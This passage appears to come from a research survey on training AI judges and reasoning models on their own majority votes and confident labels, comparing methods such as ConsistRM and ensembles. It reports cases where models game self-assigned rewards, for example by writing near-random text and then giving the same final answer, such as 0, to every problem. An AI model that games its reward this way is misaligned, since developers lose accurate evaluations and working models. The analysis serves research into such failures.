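| Judge | GPT-4, with judge training | GPT-4, without | People, with judge training | People, without |
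| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.0% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| After tuning on human-ranked data | 51.5% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 56.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 63.0% |
| Round 2 | 55.1% | 52.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Round 3 | 58.6% | 55.7% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
| Round 4 | 57.4% | 53.0% | 63.0% | 61.5% |

From round 2 onwards, the judge with judge training scored higher on both measures than the one without it. But the differences are small (on 170 pairs, four percentage points is about seven pairs), and after four rounds its agreement with people was almost the same as at the start. The paper's conclusion that judging improved is fair relative to the version without judge training, but much harder to defend relative to the original model.

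The drop in round 1 and the recovery in round 2 are hard to explain simply. The judge agreed with people most often after the second round, when its scores had already moved above 4.7. So a judge's use of the scale can drift badly without its ranking of answers getting worse, at least for a round or two. Agreement fell later, while the researchers were training only the model's answers. They attribute the fall to the growing difference between those answers and the human-written answers in the test.

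The answers did improve, with the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rising from 22.9% to 39.4%. Tuning on human-ranked data had already brought it to 25.5%, and four rounds without judge training reached 35.5%. Training the judge on its own judgments therefore accounts for about 4 points of the 16.5-point gain. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

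The researchers also had to restrain the judge's preference for long answers. They treated answers with scores close to the top as equally good and trained towards the shortest. The setting that determined how close a score had to be was 0 in the first round, when they used a fixed length limit instead, then 0.32 and then 0.4. This rule, which came from outside the judge, kept average length from growing much, but they had no comparable rule against high scores.

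### ConsistRM and its memory of past labels

The Meta-Rewarding judge could change its standards completely between one round and the next. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, tried to prevent this by making each new label depend partly on the old ones. Their judge gives eight verdicts on a pair, each with a written critique. A verdict counts as −1 if it favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second, and the average of the eight is the current vote. The label is then:

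label = sign of (current vote + average of the pair's past labels)

Suppose the current vote is −0.2, which is a 60% majority for the first answer. The pair's past labels average +0.5, as they would if three out of four had favoured the second answer. The sum is +0.3, so the label becomes "the second answer is better", overruling the current majority. In reinforcement learning, a verdict that matches the label receives a reward of 1, and one that contradicts it receives −1. If the sum is exactly zero, no verdict counts as correct and the pair receives no reward.

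A second, smaller reward is given for agreement in the reasoning. Among the verdicts that match the label, those whose critiques are most similar in meaning to the other critiques receive an extra 0.1.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and tested it on five benchmarks. RMB, one of the five, covers both helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training | Average of five | RewardBench | RMB |
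| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.9 | 81.6 | 78.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 72.5 | 85.4 | 78.2 |
| Plain majority vote | 71.7 | 85.3 | 74.2 |
| ConsistRM's label rule alone | 72.2 | 84.9 | 78.1 |
| ConsistRM in full | 73.5 | 85.6 | 79.1 |
| ConsistRM without the memory | 70.4 | 84.3 | 74.2 |
| ConsistRM without the current vote | 72.3 | 85.5 | 76.7 |

The plain majority vote raised the average slightly but lowered the RMB score by 4.6 points. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have seen a gain as large as the one from human labels.

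ConsistRM's most surprising result is that it beat training on human labels, 73.5 to 72.5, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the run with human labels had no reward for similar critiques. With the label rule alone, ConsistRM scored 72.2, slightly below the human labels but still good for a method that takes its labels from the judge. This suggests that its lead came from the critique reward, which a developer could presumably combine with human labels.

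The memory is the most important part of the design. Removing it lowered the average to 70.4, below both the plain vote and the untrained model. The critique reward is a reward for agreement, and it seems to do harm when the labels can change. Qwen3-4B's average on two benchmarks also fell, from 66.7 with the label rule alone to about 65.5, when Liang and colleagues rewarded the judge's confidence in its least certain or final words instead of the similarity of its critiques.

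The last row of the table omits the current vote, so a pair's label depends only on its past labels and should stay wherever it began. A judge trained on these nearly frozen labels still averaged 72.3, better than one trained on a fresh majority vote each time. Much of the memory's benefit may therefore come from keeping the labels near the seed model's first verdicts. The memory would then act like a strong penalty for moving away from the seed model.

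### When the first label is wrong

On its first pass over a pair, the judge has no past labels, so the vote alone decides the label. Suppose that five of its eight verdicts on the wool jumper favour boiling water. The vote is 0.25 for boiling water, so boiling water becomes the label. The memory records the label but not the margin, so it stores this 5–3 result as a full 1.

Suppose the judge then learns from other pairs that heat shrinks wool, and on the next pass seven of its eight verdicts favour cold water. The vote is 0.75 for cold water and the memory is 1 for boiling water, so boiling water wins by 0.25. Training then penalises the seven correct verdicts and rewards the wrong one. Even eight correct verdicts would only bring the sum to zero, which suspends the label for that pass but doesn't reverse it.

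A judge that had improved to 80% accuracy on this pair would give eight correct verdicts in a row only 17% of the time. The other 83% of the time, it would be trained on the wrong label again. A simple majority vote would give it the right label 94% of the time.

Early mistakes lose influence as labels accumulate, as Liang and colleagues argue, but only for pairs whose labels have varied. If every past label is the same, their average stays at 1 however many there are, so an error is as hard to remove on the fourth pass as on the second. Suspending a label reduces the influence of past labels. With one wrong label and one blank, the average is 0.5, and seven correct verdicts out of eight are enough to reverse the error.

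The memory preserves correct first labels as strongly as incorrect ones. This is a net benefit if most first labels are right and later training would otherwise corrupt them, and the benchmark results suggest that this was the case here.

Liang and colleagues also checked the labels against human preferences and found that accuracy rose from 80.25% at the start to 87.31% after 160 training steps and 91.5% after 320. This is among the best evidence against a purely pessimistic view of self-training, because accuracy would not have changed if training had only confirmed the judge's existing verdicts. The memory probably didn't cause most of the improvement. With 64 pairs per step, one pass over the roughly 12,000 training pairs takes about 190 steps. According to the published algorithm, the memory was still empty for every pair during that pass, when more than half of the improvement took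 place. More likely, the judge learned from correctly labelled pairs and applied this to others, as the theorems about neighbouring examples allow.

In a further test, removing the wrongly labelled pairs and retraining the judge barely changed the benchmark average, from 73.5 to 73.3, so the wrong labels had done little damage to the scores. The test doesn't show what happened to the judge's verdicts on those pairs, which is where confirmation of the errors would appear.

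### How far ConsistRM did without human labels

In ConsistRM, the judge supplied the training labels, but Liang and colleagues used human labels to select the training pairs. They nonetheless describe the method as training without human annotations. The pairs came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. Before training, the researchers had the model judge each pair eight times and discarded the pairs on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. For Qwen3-8B, this left 12,098 pairs.

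A developer without labels could not do this. Discarding every pair on which all eight verdicts agreed would remove the correct unanimous verdicts along with the wrong ones.

It is less clear that the selection inflated the results. It removed only pairs that the model already judged correctly, so it must have lowered the accuracy of the first labels, which makes 80.25% a surprisingly high starting point. It also kept every pair on which the model was unanimous and wrong. Removing all unanimous pairs without looking at the human labels might even work better, since the judge would then never train on its most consistent errors, although it would also never correct them.

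### Reward models that keep their most confident labels

Some judges are reward models that write no reasoning. Such a model reads an answer, or a pair of answers, and returns a number, which a developer can convert into a probability that one answer is better. Instead of collecting repeated samples, the developer can keep the labels to which the model gives a high probability. This is still a form of self-agreement, because a probability of 0.8 means about the same as 12 matching verdicts out of 15. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) treats self-rewarding and selection by confidence as two versions of one approach, in which a model makes its own labels by enforcing consistency.

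He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. They trained two models on some human labels, had each model label the remaining pairs, and kept the labels that met a confidence threshold of 0.8. They then retrained each model from its original checkpoint on the human labels and the new ones together. A third model, PairRM, had already been built to predict preferences, so they gave it no further human labels.

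| Model and RewardBench score | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B, overall | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Llama3-8B, Chat Hard | 40.8 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2B, overall | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-2B, Chat Hard | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 37.5 |
| PairRM, overall | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |
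| PairRM, Chat Hard | 53.3 | 43.2 | 38.4 | 43.0 | – |

Llama started with 43,750 human labels, a sixteenth of the full set. Training it on a quarter of the set without self-training gave 83.7, so the model's own confident labels helped about as much as 131,000 more human labels would have. By round 3, pseudo-labels made up 87.6% of its training data. The other 12.4% were human labels, which stayed in every round. That share is not far below the minimum of 16 in 100 that helped Arazo and colleagues' image classifiers.

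PairRM had no such anchor during self-training. Its overall score rose by 12 points while its score on Chat Hard fell by 10. The number of pairs that passed the filter grew from 153,000 to 281,000, which anyone without labels would have taken for progress. He, Wang and colleagues attribute falls on Chat Hard to a conflict with the ordinary Chat category, because one tends to reward long answers and the other short ones. That explanation fits Gemma, which scored equally badly on Chat Hard when it trained on all the human labels. It fits PairRM less well, because PairRM's Chat score rose by only 1.3 points. It is reasonable to suspect that self-training confirmed a preference for long answers, but without a version of PairRM trained on human labels, there is no way to separate that from the effect of the new data.

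PairRM is also a counterexample. Its safety score rose from 39.8, which is worse than guessing, to 84.1 after one round of training on its own labels. If it had labelled many safety pairs and trained on them, that should have reinforced its errors. The unlabelled data could have supplied new prompts and answers about safety, but not the correct preferences. What PairRM learned from other kinds of pairs must have carried over to safety, much as Wang and colleagues' judge improved on safety after training only on reasoning prompts.

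He, Wang and colleagues also checked whether Gemma's rise in confidence was justified. After three rounds, its stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of correct answers more closely than before, so the model wasn't simply becoming more certain of everything. But this check averages over many pairs, so it can miss errors concentrated in one topic. If a model is 95% confident on each of 1,000 pairs and right on 950, it is perfectly calibrated even if all 50 errors are on the same topic.

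### A weaker filter and a proof that assumes too much

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, used a much looser filter. Their reward model estimates the probability that each answer is good. At first they kept a pair if one answer scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few pairs met this condition, they switched to pairs whose probabilities differed by at least 0.3. They had also tried stricter thresholds, which gave less consistent improvements.

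The reward model began with 15% of the human labels. Across four datasets and three models, self-training raised its accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, nearly matching training on all the labels. For example, Llama 3 8B rose from 56.9% to 68.6% on a set of human preferences about helpfulness, compared with 70.5% when trained on every label. Self-training that started with 60% of the human labels gave 71.8%, slightly better than using all of them. When GPT-4o supplied the initial 15% instead of people, the result was 67.6%.

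Most of the models started only a little above chance, and the gains were smallest where the first model was already well trained. On questions from Stack Overflow, a programming site, Llama 3 8B did as well with 15% of the data as with the full set, and self-training added only 1.8 points. Some of the larger gains might therefore come as much from additional training as from the information in the new labels.

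The second round helped least, and it lowered accuracy for one model on one dataset. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model repeatedly selecting easy pairs that it already judged correctly. Accuracy rose again when they switched to pairs that the model found harder to separate. A filter that required more confidence each round would keep selecting easy pairs, from which the model could learn little more.

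They also offer a proof that no round of training can lower the reward model's accuracy, but its assumptions don't imply this. The assumptions are that the first model is right more than half the time and that its confident labels are too. A model with 70% accuracy whose confident labels are only 60% right would satisfy both, and training on those labels could easily make it worse. The proof takes for granted the point in dispute, that training on mostly correct labels won't make the model less accurate.

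Even if the conclusion were true, it would be compatible with confirmation, since overall accuracy also rose in the worked example with 100 pairs.

*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, takes more precautions. A separate function converts the reward model's scores into probabilities, and the method refits this function after every pass using only human-labelled comparisons. The pseudo-labels therefore can't directly raise the confidence used to select them. Each round also replaces all the old pseudo-labels and restarts the reward model from random settings, so a wrong label has to pass the confidence test again every round.

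### A judge that revises until its languages agree

Agreement can also mislead a judge that undergoes no training. The judge in *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) decides whether an answer is correct by translating the case into several other languages and judging each version separately. If the verdicts differ, the judge adds them all, with their reasons, to its criteria and tries again. The procedure tries to increase agreement and also uses it to decide when to stop. It ends when agreement between pairs of languages exceeds 0.8 or after three rounds. With four translations, a single dissenting verdict lowers agreement to 0.5, so the judge stops early only when the verdicts are unanimous.

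Translation is a better source of disagreement than repeated sampling. Fu and Lu found that at least one verdict was right more often across several languages than across the same number of samples in one language. But on XCOPA, a test of causal reasoning, a vote across languages was right only 49.0% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the judge's ordinary verdict. Revision raised accuracy to 63.4% on XCOPA and from 67.0% to 72.9% on Wino-X, a test of common sense. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved on XCOPA.

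The improvement came from cases where the judge's verdicts in different languages disagreed. The first revision corrected 12% to 14% of the wrong verdicts in those cases, but only 3% where the verdicts already agreed. The stopping rule therefore ends the process when the verdicts agree, which is when the judge is least likely to correct a mistake, though the low correction rate suggests that continuing wouldn't help much.

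Accuracy peaked after three rounds of revision, while agreement between languages kept rising through the fifth. Fu and Lu describe the later judge as "more self-consistent but less accurate", and suggest that further rounds suppressed useful disagreement. They needed the correct answers to choose three rounds as the limit, because a developer who tracked only agreement would have continued.

The judge's weights don't change, so nothing carries over from one case to the next. Running every case through several languages and rounds takes a lot of compute, so Fu and Lu suggest using the revised verdicts to fine-tune a judge that needs less. Verdicts that were wrong in every language from the start would then enter its training data unrevised.

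## Experiments with majority-vote rewards in reasoning tasks

The longest experiments on training a model with its own majority vote used models that solve problems, mostly in mathematics. The training signal is the same as for a judge rewarded for matching its own majority vote. These experiments ran for hundreds or thousands of steps, while many judges train for only a few rounds. The problems also have known answers, which researchers can keep out of training and use to check the votes.

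### Early gains and a sudden collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. The most common answer to each problem became its label, and the researchers updated the model's weights before drawing the next 16 problems. For comparison, they also trained a version of the model on true answers, and they tested both versions on competition problems outside the training sets.

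At first, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on true answers. On all three training sets, the self-trained model's peak accuracy was roughly double the untrained model's, and on two of them it matched the best accuracy of the model trained on true answers. On the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, the self-trained model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. It then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

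As accuracy collapsed, the model's self-assigned reward jumped, and so did its KL divergence from the seed model, which measures how far its output probabilities had moved. The model now wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under a majority-vote reward and can be easier to learn than mathematics. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH, an easier set of 12,000 problems, when training continued for more than two passes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline in three other Qwen models during majority-vote training on MATH.

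At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen any problem twice. Repeated training on the same wrong answers therefore can't explain the decline. The model must have learned something that carried over to new problems, namely that giving the same answer earns a reward.

The result was different when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only 30 competition problems. Its samples for nearly every problem converged on a single answer, but its accuracy on the set stayed high. The researchers suspect that once all the samples for a problem agree, the rewards no longer differ and the model has nothing more to learn from it. With a small set, learning would then stop before the model found the shortcut. This explanation fits experiments by He and colleagues, in which training on small sets was also stable.

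Shafayat and colleagues also found ways to avoid or delay the collapse on DAPO. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so they could tell when to stop with true answers to only 1% of the problems (about 174). Training was also much more stable when they took all the labels from the seed model's votes and never updated them. Finally, they trained only on the one-third of problems where the seed model's samples agreed most. The model remained stable for three passes through this subset, about as many steps as one pass through the full set. This method requires no true answers, but it leaves out the problems the model could learn most from.

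### A model that answered 0

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen and Llama models with majority-vote rewards. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems, improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

They print two of the model's responses from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It then gives 0 as the final answer in both. Every sample for each problem ended in 0, so all of them received the full reward.

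The model could still solve these problems. The reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in training kept that answer consistent with the reasoning. A judge could fail in the same way by correctly explaining that boiling water shrinks wool and then choosing the answer that recommends boiling water. Comparing each verdict with its reasoning would expose this failure, but sampling more verdicts would not.

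Results depended heavily on the seed model. In the main comparison, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, improved under majority voting without later collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. Rahman and colleagues then trained the base version of that Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on about 43,500 worked solutions. Majority-vote training now improved the model substantially, but not when the fine-tuning used only the final solutions, without the reasoning that led to them.

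Before the extra preparation, Llama had often reached right answers through reasoning that did not support them. Rahman and colleagues argue that such models memorise answers instead of learning methods that apply to new problems. If the same is true of judges, a seed model's accuracy only partly indicates whether it is suitable for self-training, because the model may reach correct judgments through faulty reasoning.

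### Sampling noise and a wrong majority

A majority vote can produce a wrong label because the particular sample was unlucky or because the model's most likely answer is wrong. No number of samples would fix the second kind of error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two mathematically. Its theory assumes that each question has only two possible answers, which suits a pairwise judge better than the mathematics problems in the paper's experiments.

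Let ρ be the probability that a single answer is right, and let m be the number of samples. The chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's true majority is then at most:

e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This limit shrinks quickly as m grows, but a larger m makes the label more accurate only if ρ is above one half. If a judge is right about a pair in 60% of samples, going from 15 verdicts to 101 cuts the chance of a wrong label from 21% to about 2%. If it is right in only 40% of samples, the same change raises that chance from 79% to 98%. Correcting a wrong majority requires an anchor, such as a tool that can check the answer.

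In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used majority-vote rewards to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME25, a difficult mathematics competition. The average share of samples that gave the most common answer approached 100%, but almost none of the voted labels were correct. Accuracy ended at zero, though the fall means little because the untrained model had scored only 0.8%. A developer without the true answers would have seen the model becoming steadily more consistent.

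The study also tested multiple-choice questions, which are closer to a judge's task than open mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy before and after majority-vote training on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

| Model | MATH-500 (open answers) | GPQA Diamond (4 options) | MMLU-Pro mathematics (10 options) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.7 → 62.3 | 24.1 → 23.5 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
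| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5 → 70.9 | 29.6 → 28.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0 → 79.5 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.2 → 77.9 | 25.8 → 28.4 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.3 → 57.4 | 26.4 → 27.9 | 43.5 → collapsed |

All five models improved on the open-ended problems, but three of them got worse or collapsed on the ten-option questions. The smallest model's final score of 10.9% is about what it would get by choosing the same letter every time. The table doesn't show whether the short list of options or the longer training made collapse easier, because the ten-option runs also lasted over 3,000 steps, compared with about 600 for MATH-500.

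### Why training on wrong votes can still work

Zhang and colleagues' proof that a majority-vote reward drives the likeliest answer to a probability of 1 treats each problem separately. From that point of view, voting should teach a model nothing new, since it only returns the answer the model already prefers. Yet it often works well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, list eight comparisons from earlier papers in which it delivered between 55% and 111% of the gain from training on true answers. (The figures above 100% come from models that trained on the test questions.)

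Their explanation is that a model learns from many problems at once. Each problem in a batch pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the weights move by the sum of these pushes. When Wilson and colleagues measured this in three models, with batches of 64 or 128 problems, a problem's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the damage depends on whether the wrong labels in a batch all push the weights in the same direction.

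Suppose a batch contains 100 wrong labels, each pushing with a strength of 1. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and add up to a push of only about 10, the square root of 100. If they all point the same way, they add up to 100. Pushes from true answers share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the size of the batch. In a large enough batch, they outweigh any number of unrelated errors, but not errors that share a direction.

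Wilson and colleagues call the part of the update that points away from the true-answer direction misdirection. As the batch grows, its size relative to the true-answer update approaches:

ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of problems with a wrong label, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of an error and of a true-answer push. ρ_e measures how much the errors point the same way, and ρ_g measures the same for the true-answer pushes. If ρ_e is zero, the misdirection disappears, no matter how many labels are wrong.

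In Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ_e was close to zero. On problems where the majority was wrong, the alignment of the errors was 0.0002, no higher than for random rewards, while the alignment of the true-answer pushes was 0.0066. This is plausible for mathematics, where a wrong answer of 12 to one problem has little in common with a wrong answer of 7/3 to another. In the first training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 of the problems that Wilson and colleagues analysed. They estimate that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of these 76 problems.

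They then compared the direction of the majority-vote update with that of the true-answer update in five models. They used the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite directions. After they corrected for the limited number of problems, the cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 in every model, with values above 1 due to sampling error. The margin of error was wider for the two Llama models, extending down to about 0.92.

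To find out whether the number of errors or their pattern matters more, the researchers corrupted some of the rewards based on true answers. They either chose which rewards to corrupt at random or marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right.

| Share of rewards corrupted | Cosine, random errors | Cosine, errors that follow the length rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
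| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors left the direction unchanged, but the same number of errors based on length eventually reversed it. This is the paper's most important result for judges, because their biases often follow rules of this kind.

Experiments by Rahman and colleagues, which used longer training, provide some independent support. For a fixed share of problems, they replaced the true answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen on puzzles about graphs, did worse once half the labels were wrong, so tolerance for wrong labels depends on the model and the subject.

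### How long the benefit lasts

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with rewards from majority votes and once with rewards from true answers. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which the model did not train on. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer had become right on 13 of those 66 (20%), compared with about 7% from resampling alone. Training on some problems had corrected the model's majority answer to others, which an account that treats each problem separately can't explain.

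Still, training on true answers produced better results. Across all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. But it raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from true answers. Vote accuracy matters more for continued self-training because the votes supply the next labels. Most of the improvement from majority-vote training came from single answers agreeing more often with a majority that was already right.

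These results don't contradict the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, because the training runs were very different. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 problems, with two weight updates per step, for a total of 52 updates. Shafayat and colleagues' model took 400 to 600 updates at the same learning rate to reach its peak accuracy. It also trained on only 16 problems at a time. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the shared signal became stronger than the problem-specific noise only once batches reached about 37 to 66 problems.

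Some evidence suggests that the errors would have added up in a longer run. Across nine consecutive steps, the majority-vote errors pointed slightly in the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.030 between steps, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for true answers. Their sum grew a little faster than the sum of unrelated errors would have. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may also accumulate when a model trains on the same problems repeatedly, though their runs did not repeat problems.

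Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained a model repeatedly on the same 30 competition problems, using either majority votes or the true answers as the reward. Agreement rose with both rewards, so rising agreement is not in itself a sign of trouble. But it rose much faster with majority votes, and accuracy levelled off around step 125, soon after agreement reached its limit. Majority-vote training raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the true answers raised it to 62.7%. Some of that gap must come from memorising the answers, because the researchers tested the model on the problems it had trained on.

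The two teams also reported different results for labels from the seed model. Shafayat and colleagues found that these labels gave about the same performance as fresh votes and made training more stable. Wilson and colleagues found that, by step 20, labels from the seed model delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh votes, although the two sets of labels were almost equally accurate. Both findings can be true, since old labels may slow learning at each step but still be safer over a long run because they don't get worse if the model collapses.

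### What carries over to judges

A pairwise judge that always picks the first answer agrees with itself perfectly, unless it must also pick the same answer when the order is swapped. A judge that always picks the longer answer would still pass this test. This collapse would be harder to notice than a solver that answers 0 to everything, because longer answers are often better and the judge could stay well above 50% accuracy while ignoring the content of the answers.

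Wilson and colleagues' reassuring result applies only partly to judges, because wrong votes do more damage when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a solver answers a mathematics problem 16 times. A wrong answer wins with six votes, three answers are right, and the other seven are wrong in various ways. Those seven still receive the correct reward of 0. For a judge, a wrong majority reverses every reward, because each wrong verdict earns 1 and each right verdict earns 0. Training on that pair then moves the weights in exactly the opposite direction from training on a true label.

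Suppose that a judge trains on 100 pairs, 80 labelled correctly and 20 incorrectly, and that every pair could teach it to check whether an answer addresses the question. If all pairs have equal influence, the 20 wrong labels cancel out 20 of the right ones, so the judge learns this lesson at 60% of the strength that true labels would give. But if the 20 wrongly labelled pairs are the only ones about washing wool, all the training on that subject is wrong, and only what the judge learns from other subjects can counteract it. Self-training could therefore make the judge worse at evaluating answers about wool even as it improves overall.

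A judge's errors are also more likely than a solver's to share a direction. A preference for long answers or invented citations affects every subject, much like the length rule in Wilson and colleagues' test. When they used one existing reward model to supply rewards for mathematics, the resulting update had a cosine of 0.982 with the true-answer update. This deviation is small but measurable, and a larger batch would not remove it.

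The way most judges train should give them some protection. Shafayat and colleagues' model produced new labels after every update, so each change in its behaviour immediately affected what it learned next. A judge that trains in separate rounds produces all the labels for a round before its weights change, and the Self-Taught Evaluators judge trained for only five rounds. Its labels also came from the way the response pairs were constructed, not from a vote. Judges trained by continuous reinforcement learning, as in ConsistRM, learn more like the solvers do, although a plain majority-vote reward slightly raised the ConsistRM judge's average score.

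Limiting training to a few rounds does not guarantee that a model will avoid collapse. The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding nearly collapsed after one round. Each round included many weight updates, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how much optimization pressure the training applies.

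## Controlled tests of ways to limit drift

When self-training goes wrong, the rewards usually become less accurate, favour wrong answers and track the model's own confidence at the same time, so an ordinary training run can't show which of these changes causes the harm. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, varied them separately. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on computer-generated arithmetic problems, and added errors of a chosen amount and kind to the correct rewards.

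### Three measures of reward error

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 and the model's five samples are 15, 15, 15, 12 and 9. A majority vote makes 15 the label, so the samples get rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The true rewards would be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0.

- **Reward noise** is the average gap between the reward given and the true reward. Four of the five rewards are wrong, so the noise is 0.8.
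- **Self-feedback bias** is 1 minus the average gap between the reward given and the reward that the model's own votes would give. Here the two are identical, so the bias is 1. If the developer used the true rewards instead, it would be 0.2.
- **Symmetry bias** measures the direction of the errors. It is the ratio of missed rewards to undeserved rewards, minus the ratio of right answers to wrong answers. A negative value means that undeserved rewards are more common than random errors would make them.

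In the example, the vote misses one reward and gives three undeserved ones, a ratio of 1/3. There is one right answer to four wrong ones, a ratio of 1/4. The symmetry bias is therefore +0.08, which suggests a slight excess of missed rewards even though three of the four errors are undeserved rewards. This can happen on any single problem where a wrong answer wins the vote, so the measure is more useful over a batch. Adding a second problem with five right answers leaves the first ratio at 1/3 but raises the second to 6/4, and the bias becomes −1.17.

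For a judge with only two possible verdicts, a wrong majority reverses every reward, so the noise is always 1.

### Undeserved rewards do more harm than missed ones

More noise slowed training and lowered the accuracy it reached, and enough noise made training collapse. Tan and colleagues found that, for the same amount of noise, accuracy was higher when more of the errors were missed rewards. A missed reward weakens the push towards a right answer, while an undeserved reward also pushes the model towards a wrong one.

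In another experiment, they trained the model with ordinary majority votes and used the true answers to correct some of the rewards.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of undeserved rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of undeserved rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of undeserved rewards | 83.1% |
| All undeserved rewards | 96.0% |
| All missed rewards | 74.8% |

Removing half of the undeserved rewards helped more than restoring every missed one. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with constant noise, because a wrong majority produces more undeserved rewards than missed ones. In the five-sample example, the ratio is three to one, so removing half of the undeserved rewards would fix more errors than restoring all the missed ones.

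In the run with the 96.0% result, removing every undeserved reward left all the samples with a reward of 0 whenever the majority was wrong, so the model learned nothing from those problems. The run was therefore equivalent to discarding those problems and training on the rest. A developer who could identify the wrong labels could do the same without knowing the right ones, but agreement alone can't identify wrong labels.

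When the reward closely followed the model's own votes, training was more effective if the majority was right and more harmful if it was wrong. A good remedy would therefore weaken the link between the reward and the votes mainly where the model is wrong.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. Some remedies add such evidence from other models, tools or people, while others add none and change how much weight the vote gets in training. Researchers tested most of these remedies only on models that solve problems. Only CoVerRL has before-and-after scores on a benchmark for judges, while CREAM concerns a model that ranks its own answers.

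### Several models voting together

Tan and colleagues' remedy replaces the model's own vote with the vote of a group of models, called an ensemble. By default, the ensemble is two copies of the same seed model. Each copy trains on a different part of the data, but both answer every problem, and their pooled answers decide the label. After training, the developer merges their weights into one model.

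The reward also depends on the ensemble's confidence. At a confidence of 60%, the reward is 60% of the ordinary vote reward plus 40% of the answer's share of the votes. A winning answer with 60% of the votes gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and a losing answer with 20% gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so a correct answer that loses the vote still gets some reward.

The table compares the ensemble with other training methods. The first column of results is for a 7-billion-parameter model tested on competition mathematics, with an ensemble of two models. The other columns are for the small arithmetic model, with an ensemble of four.

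| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Arithmetic, average accuracy | Arithmetic, at least one of 16 answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.7 | 41.5 | 89.2 |
| The model's own majority vote | 33.0 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| Best other self-rewarding method | 35.3 | 60.4 | 61.5 |
| Ensemble | 37.5 | 71.5 | 75.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 93.2 | 95.5 |

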